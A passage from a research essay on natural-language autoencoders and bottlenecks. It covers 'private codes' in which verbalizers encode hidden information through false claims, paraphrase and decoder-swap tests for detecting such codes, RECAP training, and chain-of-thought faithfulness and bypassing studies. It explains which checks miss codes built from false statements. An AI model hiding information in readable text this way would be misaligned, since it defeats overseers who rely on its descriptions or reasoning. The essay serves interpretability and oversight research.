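L2X chooses pixels, so an encoder that writes sentences might behave differently. Dingeto tested this in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, using natural language autoencoders for small models trained on invented stories. Each story followed a template with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The activation came from a point after the name, place and object but before the activity and ending, so Dingeto could know exactly what it could contain.

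All five standard training runs, three with these stories and two with stories about a marketplace, produced what Dingeto called private codes, which are false claims that the reconstruction still depends on. In one example, Mia was in a forest with a compass, and later juggled and found a bead. The reconstruction score was 0.94, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table shows how far the score fell when Dingeto changed each claim.

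| Claim in the description | True? | Fall in the score |
|---|---|---|
| The character is Mia | Yes | 0.01 |
| She is at the market | No | 0.10 |
| She is carrying a mirror | No | 0.11 |
| She goes on to paint | No | 0.14 |
| She finds a shell | No | 0.00 |

The reconstructor relied on the market, the mirror and the painting, and hardly at all on Mia's name. The activity is the clearest case, because the story hadn't reached it when the activation was recorded. The verbalizer had learned to fill in all five details, and training apparently made the ones it had to make up useful for reconstruction.

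A false claim can also help the reconstructor without being part of a code. Naming the wrong Korean king, for example, would help any reconstructor that knows some history. To separate such claims from codes, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with an independent one that had never trained on the pair's descriptions. In the parts of the descriptions that held codes, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims kept their effect, so the drop wasn't just due to a weaker reconstructor. A third reconstructor, trained on differently worded templates, gave nearly the same results.

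This is convincing evidence that ordinary training can produce private codes, even without a reward for secrecy. It is less clear how often this happens elsewhere. The templates required the verbalizer to name an activity and an ending that the activation couldn't contain, so those words could carry other information. A verbalizer that writes freely can leave such details out.

### What the released autoencoder relies on

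Dingeto also audited the autoencoder that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. Its descriptions of ordinary web text reached a reconstruction score of 0.84. A language model picked out 1,517 specific claims in the descriptions and changed them one at a time. The reconstruction depended on 2.1% of the claims when the threshold for a meaningful fall in the score was 0.05. Stricter and looser thresholds gave 1.6% and 4.2%.

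The figure is a lower bound. In a control test, the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Descriptions also tend to repeat facts, so changing one mention may leave others in place. But careless editing can make the figure much too high. When a different model did the editing, about a third of the edits changed more than the intended claim, and the apparent dependence rose roughly sevenfold.

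Simple linear readouts of the activation recovered specific facts only about a third as well as the general topic, so most of the specifics probably weren't in the activation. A private code therefore doesn't seem to be the reason for the low figure. Dingeto also altered the descriptions in several ways and measured the reconstruction again.

| Change to the description | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|
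| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Synonyms | 0.70 |
| Small grammatical words hidden | 0.72 |
| Words shuffled | 0.32 |
| Content words hidden | 0.04 |

Paraphrasing the text preserved most of the reconstructor's score, while shuffling the words cut it by more than half and hiding the content words reduced it to almost nothing. This suggests that the reconstructor relies on the text's general meaning, because a paraphrase should have destroyed most of the information if it were in the exact wording.

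Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got similar results with Claude models. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its bullet points or translating it into French lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Rewriting descriptions for coherence or shortening them to two or three sentences lowered the score more, but those changes remove content, so the larger drop isn't evidence of a code. The researchers still think a code would probably emerge under enough optimisation pressure.

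### What paraphrases and decoder swaps can detect

These results are consistent with the private codes in the invented stories, because paraphrasing can't detect every kind of code. Paraphrasing removes information carried by the choice between phrases like "struggles with" and "finds hard", shuffling removes information carried by order, and translation removes information carried by spelling and most word choices. But a paraphrase or translation of "Mia is at the market" still places her at a market. If the reconstructor has learned to treat "market" as a sign of the forest, it may well do the same with "bazaar" or "marché". So the original tests are good evidence against codes in style and order, but weak evidence against codes made of false statements.

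Even a small loss is hard to interpret. Paraphrasing lowered the released autoencoder's score from 0.84 to 0.75. The original wording may have carried a small hidden code, or the paraphrase may have dropped exact terms that the activation represented. Someone comparing the two versions may be able to tell which by checking whether the paraphrase dropped anything an ordinary reader would have noticed.

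Swapping the decoder can catch both kinds of code, provided the new decoder hasn't trained on the encoder's texts. The test also needs a control, because a weaker decoder does worse with any text. Dingeto used the true claims as the control. The test's main weakness is that two decoders can interpret text in the same way when people wouldn't. De-Diffusion's scrambled captions, which included invented words, worked well when a different image generator redrew the photographs from them, even though the captions weren't ordinary English. Only a human reader or a very different decoder can reveal this kind of shared interpretation.

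### Training the model that the text describes

Dingeto tried several ways to make descriptions more dependable. Rewarding the verbalizer for claims that affect the reconstruction raised the reward, but the share of such claims did not rise in an independent audit. The verbalizer had apparently learned to put its sentences together differently. Training the target model to bring its activations closer to their reconstructions was worse, because it erased content that had been readable.

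The method that worked, called RECAP, adds simple linear predictors to the target model while it trains. Each reads the activation and has to predict some chosen content, such as the place in the story. The target model then minimises

L = (language-modelling error) + w × (error of the added predictors),

where w sets how much the second part matters. This rewards the model for keeping the chosen content in a form that a linear readout can extract. Dingeto always checked the result with new readouts, in case the model and the added predictors had adapted to each other.

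In the invented stories, new readouts recovered the chosen content perfectly, and the model's next-word predictions barely got worse. Autoencoders trained on these models stated that content correctly nearly every time, and none of the five runs developed a code. Codes also disappeared when Dingeto protected only one of the details, and nobody has explained why.

The benefit was smaller for Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text, where the chosen content was whether any of 64 common words had appeared recently. The words stated in descriptions were correct 44% of the time with RECAP and 6% without it. Even with RECAP, much of the stated wording was false but still affected the reconstruction. New readouts were considerably more accurate than the descriptions, so Dingeto recommends using the readout to check what the description says. The readout ranked a true claim above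 a false one 96% of the time with RECAP and 82% without it.

RECAP also lacks much of what makes natural language autoencoders attractive. Someone has to choose the content in advance, but auditors often use descriptions to find things nobody thought to look for. It can't help with a model that has already finished training, and most of its effect disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the added predictors. It also guarantees only that the content is present. When Dingeto altered the activation directly, the small model's behaviour hardly changed, so the model may have stored the content without using it much.

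### Agreement in the hidden states

A language model can pass information from one part of its output to the next through its activations as well as its words. It computes activations at each word of an explanation and uses them when it writes its answer. An explanation can therefore come between the question and the answer while its words contribute very little.

Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, trained models to write an explanation of a piece of code followed by structured claims about it, such as how its running time grows with the size of the input. Training also rewarded the model when an extra predictor could recover the correct claims from the model's activations over the explanation. The predictor was right 98.6% of the time, and the structured claims were right as well, but the explanations often described a different program. For a sorting program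 whose running time grows with the square of the input size, the model made the correct claim but wrote "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass" as its explanation. In a follow-up with GPT-2, the explanations gave the correct running time in about 18% of cases, while guessing among the three options would be right 33% of the time.

The researchers had deliberately trained the model on explanations that didn't match the code, so its poor explanations are less surprising than they sound. The more useful finding is that agreement in the activations did not correct the text. Weighting the extra reward up to 10,000 times as heavily left the text unchanged, because that reward acts on the activations and not on the choice of words. In a simpler test, Ananthula and Kumarappan replaced the early activations over one explanation with those from another. The model's final claim changed to match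 the second explanation in 73 to 89% of cases, compared with 31% for a model trained without the extra reward.

A natural-language bottleneck stops information from passing through the encoder's activations only if the decoder reads the text afresh. This happens automatically when the encoder and decoder are different models. When one model does both jobs, as in Markovian transformers, the developer has to make sure that only the words carry over. Reusing stored activations to save time would let information bypass the words without changing the text.

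### What freezing the decoder prevents

A frozen decoder can't learn a code together with the encoder, but the encoder can still learn which words improve the decoder's predictions. This is probably a smaller problem than a code that both models learn together.

Jethani and colleagues' method, REAL-X, trains the predictor only on random selections, so it never adapts to the selector. Given REAL-X's selections, its own predictor identified 93.8% of digits, and the separate evaluator, trained the same way, identified 86.7%. This seven-point gap probably comes mostly from the selector adapting to its particular predictor. The gap was 85 points for L2X, whose selector and predictor adapted to each other. Two radiologists who compared four methods on chest X-rays also ranked REAL-X's selections first almost every time. At least for pixels, preventing joint adaptation seems to remove most, but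 not all, of the problem.

The second version of the language bottleneck model instead trains the decoder and leaves the encoder, GPT-5, unchanged. GPT-5 gets no feedback, so it can't develop a code, but the experiment with the missing 4s and 5s shows that a predictor can exploit habits that nobody trained into the encoder. If GPT-5 happens to write longer summaries about pupils who make many kinds of mistake, the decoder could learn to predict more wrong answers whenever a summary is long. Cues like this could explain some of the trained decoder's advantage over GPT-5, and rewriting all the summaries to the same length would be a simple way to check.

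In the main training run, the encoder and the frozen decoder are both Gemma models, so they may share associations that a teacher doesn't have. If the trained encoder's summaries raised accuracy about as much with another company's decoder, the encoder would probably have learned to describe students better. If they raised it much less, a good part of the original improvement would have come from learning to write summaries that suit Gemma.

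## Does the prediction depend on what the text says?

One can test whether predictions depend on a claim by changing only that claim in the summary and giving the decoder the same questions again. If the decoder uses the claim in its ordinary sense, its predictions will change where a human reader would expect them to and stay the same elsewhere.

### Deleting one claim

The simulated student can't subtract and fails every multiplication that involves a 9. A good summary would read: "Has mastered addition, multiplication and division. Gets subtraction wrong. Fails multiplication with 9." The table shows what a decoder should predict with and without the summary's last sentence.

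| Question | With the claim | Without it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 4 | No | Yes | Only the deleted claim predicts a mistake |
| 3 × 9 | No | Yes | Only the deleted claim predicts a mistake |
| 6 × 7 | Yes | Yes | There is no 9 |
| 9 + 4 | Yes | Yes | The claim is only about multiplication |
| 9 ÷ 3 | Yes | Yes | The claim is only about multiplication |
| 12 − 9 | No | No | The student gets every subtraction wrong |

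The last four rows matter as much as the first two. If the prediction for 9 + 4 changes from "No" to "Yes", the decoder was applying the claim to every operation with 9. If the prediction for 6 × 7 changes, the decoder was applying the claim to multiplication in general.

The deletion should change only about one prediction in 20, so a test of average accuracy could easily miss it. It is better to look at the decoder's probabilities. If S′ is the edited summary, the effect of the edit on question q is

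Δ(q) = g(q, S′) − g(q, S),

and the selectivity of the edit is the average effect on the questions that should change minus the average effect on the others. Suppose one decoder raises the probability of a correct answer from 10% to 90% for multiplications with a 9 and changes nothing else. Its selectivity is 0.8. Another decoder raises every probability by 15 points because the summary now contains one criticism fewer. Its selectivity is 0, although the edit clearly affected it.

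Replacing "9" with "7" is a stricter test, because the summary keeps its length and tone. The prediction for 9 × 4 should become "Yes", the one for 7 × 4 should become "No", and the one for 9 × 7 should stay "No". If the predictions don't change, the tester still has to check whether the summary repeats the claim elsewhere. Such repetition also affected the audit of single claims in natural language autoencoders.

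### What the student experiments measured

Berthon and van der Schaar suggest that teachers could edit summaries before the decoder uses them. For example, a teacher who has seen a pupil struggle with negative numbers in class could add that to the summary, even if the pupil's record contains few questions on the topic.

In one experiment, they removed every question about one operation from the simulated students' records and had GPT-4o summarise what was left. They then added a sentence about the missing operation to the summary, such as "The student has mastered addition except in the event of misconceptions." They did this for each of the four operations, and the extra sentence raised average accuracy from 74.9% to 79.1%.

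If a quarter of the test questions were about the missing operation and the other predictions stayed the same, accuracy on that quarter rose by about 17 points (4.2 ÷ 0.25). But the paper reports only the overall average, so it isn't clear which predictions changed. The researchers also didn't try a false sentence. The result shows that a decoder can use a plain statement on a topic the summary doesn't cover, but not that it uses the claims the encoder wrote or would follow a teacher's correction to one of them.

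Neither of their other two steering experiments tests individual claims. Giving the models hints about misconceptions during training affected average accuracy, and rewarding the word "misconception" affected how often the word appeared. The best evidence that a decoder uses specific claims is that GPT-4o predicted almost perfectly when given the students' true rules. It could hardly have done so without using the misconceptions. But those rules were short and explicit, and the encoders' summaries are often vaguer. The single-claim test would be easy to run on simulated students, because the researchers know which answers each rule affects.

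### An edit that moves every prediction

A recommender system shows how a decoder can depend on a text without using its meaning. In *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles*, Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to predict a person's film ratings from a written profile of them and details of each film. The model has no other information about the person, so the researchers argue that people can adjust their recommendations by editing their profiles.

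Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, rebuilt the system and tested this. They replaced the profile of somebody who likes romantic comedies with one for somebody whose favourite genre is crime and mystery thrillers, then compared the predicted ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, for 110 romance, 110 action and 110 crime films. The ratings rose by 0.09 for crime and by 0.06 for romance, a difference that could easily be chance. A milder edit, which kept the romantic comedies in the profile and added action scenes and thrillers, raised the ratings of all three genres by about 0.2.

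The likely cause is the training data. The model learned from people's ratings of films they had chosen themselves, and in such data a profile mainly helps to predict how generously someone rates. When Mamie and van den Bergh had the system rank a film a person had liked against 99 they hadn't reviewed, it did no better than chance. Ranking the films by popularity worked much better.

A bottleneck can force all the information about a person through a text while the decoder uses only the text's general tone. This is less of a problem with simulated students, because they answer questions about both their strengths and weaknesses. But a decoder trained on real pupils' results could similarly learn to read only a pupil's general ability from the text, since that predicts many of the answers.

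Developers can also build a system so that edits take effect. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a recommender in regular use that uses the interests in a user's edited profile at every stage, from finding candidates to ranking them. In randomised tests, several of these stages helped deliver what users had asked for.

### Reasoning that a model can bypass

In an enforced bottleneck, the decoder computes g(q, S). A model that uses chain of thought, writing out its reasoning before it answers, instead computes g(X, M), where X is the original input and M is the reasoning. Markovian transformers remove the question before the model answers, but most models still have X at that point and can ignore M.

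Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, tested how often 12 open models, with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, follow their own written structures. In one task, a model reads a chemistry student's answer, marks six to eight checklist items as true or false, and then gives a score. Each item has a fixed weight, so the checklist determines the score. The researchers changed checklist items, left the student's answer alone, and asked for the score again. They also tested the models on fact-checking, comparing statements with tables, and tracing short programs.

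They measured how often a model's answer matched its own structure before the edit, and how often it matched both before and after. On three of the four tasks, the second figure was 18 to 23 points lower on average. In fact-checking, for example, the figures were 72% and 49%.

Calculation errors could explain part of this gap. Suppose a model always relies on the checklist but adds up the weights wrongly 20% of the time. Its answer will match the checklist before the edit 80% of the time, and both before and after the edit 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). This produces a 16-point gap even though the model never bypasses the checklist.

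Somov and colleagues therefore gave the last step to an external program, so the model only had to pass on its structure. In most cases the gap fell below three points, and they conclude that much of it came from difficulty with the calculation. But the program has no access to the original input, so this change also removes the opportunity to bypass the written reasoning, in effect making it an enforced bottleneck.

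The program-tracing task gives the clearest evidence of bypassing. The largest model's answers matched its own traces 74% of the time, but matched the edited traces only 17%. It could evidently work out the result from the program itself. That is understandable, since an edited trace contradicts the program, but it means that editing the trace isn't a reliable way to control the answer.

Models were also more likely to follow an edit that introduced a mistake than one that corrected a mistake. This is unfortunate, because a doctor or teacher would mostly make corrections. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the researchers could test corrections only where the model had made a mistake, and those cases are probably harder.

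Telling the models to prioritize the edited structure had mixed results. With the strongest wording, the rate at which Qwen3 8B followed edits rose from 52% to 63% in grading but fell from 31% to 21% in fact-checking. Training it on examples of following edits raised the rate in grading to 73%. In fact-checking, the same kind of training raised accuracy from 63% to 92%, but the model followed edits no better than before.

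### Written steps matter more on hard questions

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a similar test on ordinary chain of thought. They took correct solutions by the small open model Gemma 2 9B, corrupted one step in each, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. The table shows how often the error led to a wrong final answer.

| Questions | Accuracy without interference | Corrupted step led to a wrong answer |
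|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Knowledge questions | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Jia and Mu had used corrupted numbers in the maths problems and misleading statements in the other questions, so they also swapped the two. Misleading statements caused wrong answers in 6.5% of the school maths problems, while corrupted numbers caused them in 64.5% of harder arithmetic problems. Difficulty therefore seems to matter far more than the kind of error.

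Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, found that replacing one word of a model's reasoning with its opposite affected the answer's probability in 4% of knowledge questions in English and 35% in Yoruba. The models can answer fewer questions from memory in Yoruba, so their answers depend more often on the written reasoning.

Even in an enforced bottleneck, the decoder can predict some answers from general knowledge. Edits to the summary should most affect its predictions on questions it can't answer that way, so those questions are the best to test with.

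Editing text can also overstate how much a model relies on its own reasoning. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave Qwen3-4B chains of made-up facts to follow. When they edited a written step, the final answer changed to the one the edit implied 88% of the time. When they left the words alone and replaced the activations behind them with those for a different fact, this happened 77% of the time. Some of the difference probably comes from the method, since even replacing the activations for the original fact in the prompt worked only 83% of the time. Overstatement is less of a concern when the decoder is a separate model, because the decoder receives only the words, and a teacher who corrects a summary changes only the words.

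### What stays unwritten

Even if a decoder responds correctly to every edit, we still don't know how the encoder arrived at its claims. It may have written "fails multiplication with 9" because two wrong answers both contained a 9, or because children often find the nine times table hard. Editing the summary can't distinguish these explanations. A better test would be to mark those two answers as correct in the student's record and see whether the encoder still makes the claim.

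How the decoder gets from the summary to its answer is also hidden. The student decoder outputs only "Yes" or "No", so all of its intermediate steps happen in its activations.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose opaque serial depth as a measure of how much computation can happen unseen. It is the length of the longest chain of operations between one readable point and the next, where each operation has to wait for the one before it. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. For example, adding eight numbers takes three steps, because four pairs can be added at once, then two, then one. In general, adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

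Their simplest example is a network with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a number and applies a simple function, which takes two steps. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four values, adds them up and applies the function, which takes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps. The output multiplies and adds four values, which takes three more steps. The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

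For the Gemma 3 models in the main student experiment, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds of

8,482 + 16 log₂ T for the 12B encoder, and

11,322 + 20 log₂ T for the 27B decoder,

where T is the number of tokens. Suppose the encoder's input has 1,024 tokens and the decoder's has 256. The bounds are then 8,642 steps before the first word of the summary and 11,482 between the summary and the prediction. If the encoder passed on an activation instead of a text, the two would form one unreadable chain of about 20,000 steps. By this measure, the bottleneck shortens the longest hidden stretch by a bit less than half, but the stretch that remains is still very long.

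These figures are upper bounds on what the models could do and don't show how much of this capacity the models use. They also depend on which points count as readable, which is partly a judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking whether a person can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text, and whether training mainly pushed the text to resemble human writing. The second question gives weaker grounds for calling summaries readable if their encoder was trained to maximise a decoder's accuracy. If the summaries contained a private code, they would not count as readable, and the hidden chain would be about 20,000 steps long after all.

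Being able to read the text also doesn't mean we can read the algorithm that produced it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare a readable point in a computation to a snapshot of part of that computation. If a pupil writes only "36" halfway through a problem, a teacher can read the number but can't tell how the pupil got it. Chain of thought often reveals more than this, because language models learn from text in which people write out their reasoning. A student summary usually contains only conclusions.

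### Structure lost between writer and reader

Some information may also get lost because the encoder doesn't express it clearly. Suau, Ferrando and colleagues (2026) measured this with arithmetic expressions in *The Communication Bottleneck*. One model turns an expression such as A − (B − C) into a word problem without mathematical symbols, and another tries to recover the expression from the words. A program then checks whether the two expressions are equivalent. The researchers tested every pairing of 16 models on 2,450 expressions with two to eight operations.

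The best pair, with GPT-5 as the writer and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the reader, recovered 92.9% of the expressions. Most pairs did much worse, and the choice of writer mattered a lot. Gemini and Gemma 3 27B succeeded 64.8% of the time when Gemini wrote and Gemma read, but only 4.4% when they swapped roles. This fits Berthon and van der Schaar's finding that a strong model helps more as the encoder than as the decoder.

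Expressions were harder when they were longer, more deeply nested, or nested to the right. For example, ((A − B) − C) − D is easy to describe as "start with A, then take away B, C and D in turn." But for A − (B − (C − D)), the writer has to make clear that the subtraction from A comes last. The most common error was recovering an expression with the wrong number of operations.

In about 74% of failures, none of the 16 models could recover the expression, and Suau and colleagues attribute these failures to the writer. They call this share a minimum, but the true share could be lower, because a better reader might make sense of some of these texts. The share is also high partly because many of the writers tested were weak. When the strongest models wrote, at least one reader usually succeeded, so most of the remaining failures came from the readers.

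Some of the loss comes from using prose at all. The larger Qwen3 models recovered 85 to 88% of expressions from structured formats such as JSON, 18 to 20 points more than from the best models' prose. Training also helps a lot. After about 3,600 training examples with the same operations and shapes, all ten of the trained open models wrote clearer problems than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no such training.

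A student's misconceptions can also be nested, with rules that apply only to some operations or numbers. Gemma 3 12B wrote that one simulated student did worse with "negative results or larger numbers in subtraction and occasionally addition". "Occasionally" could mean that the student sometimes fails additions with larger numbers, or that larger numbers are only sometimes the reason for a failed addition. A teacher who deleted "and occasionally addition" couldn't say which predictions should change, so even testing by intervention works only for claims clear enough to imply specific predictions.
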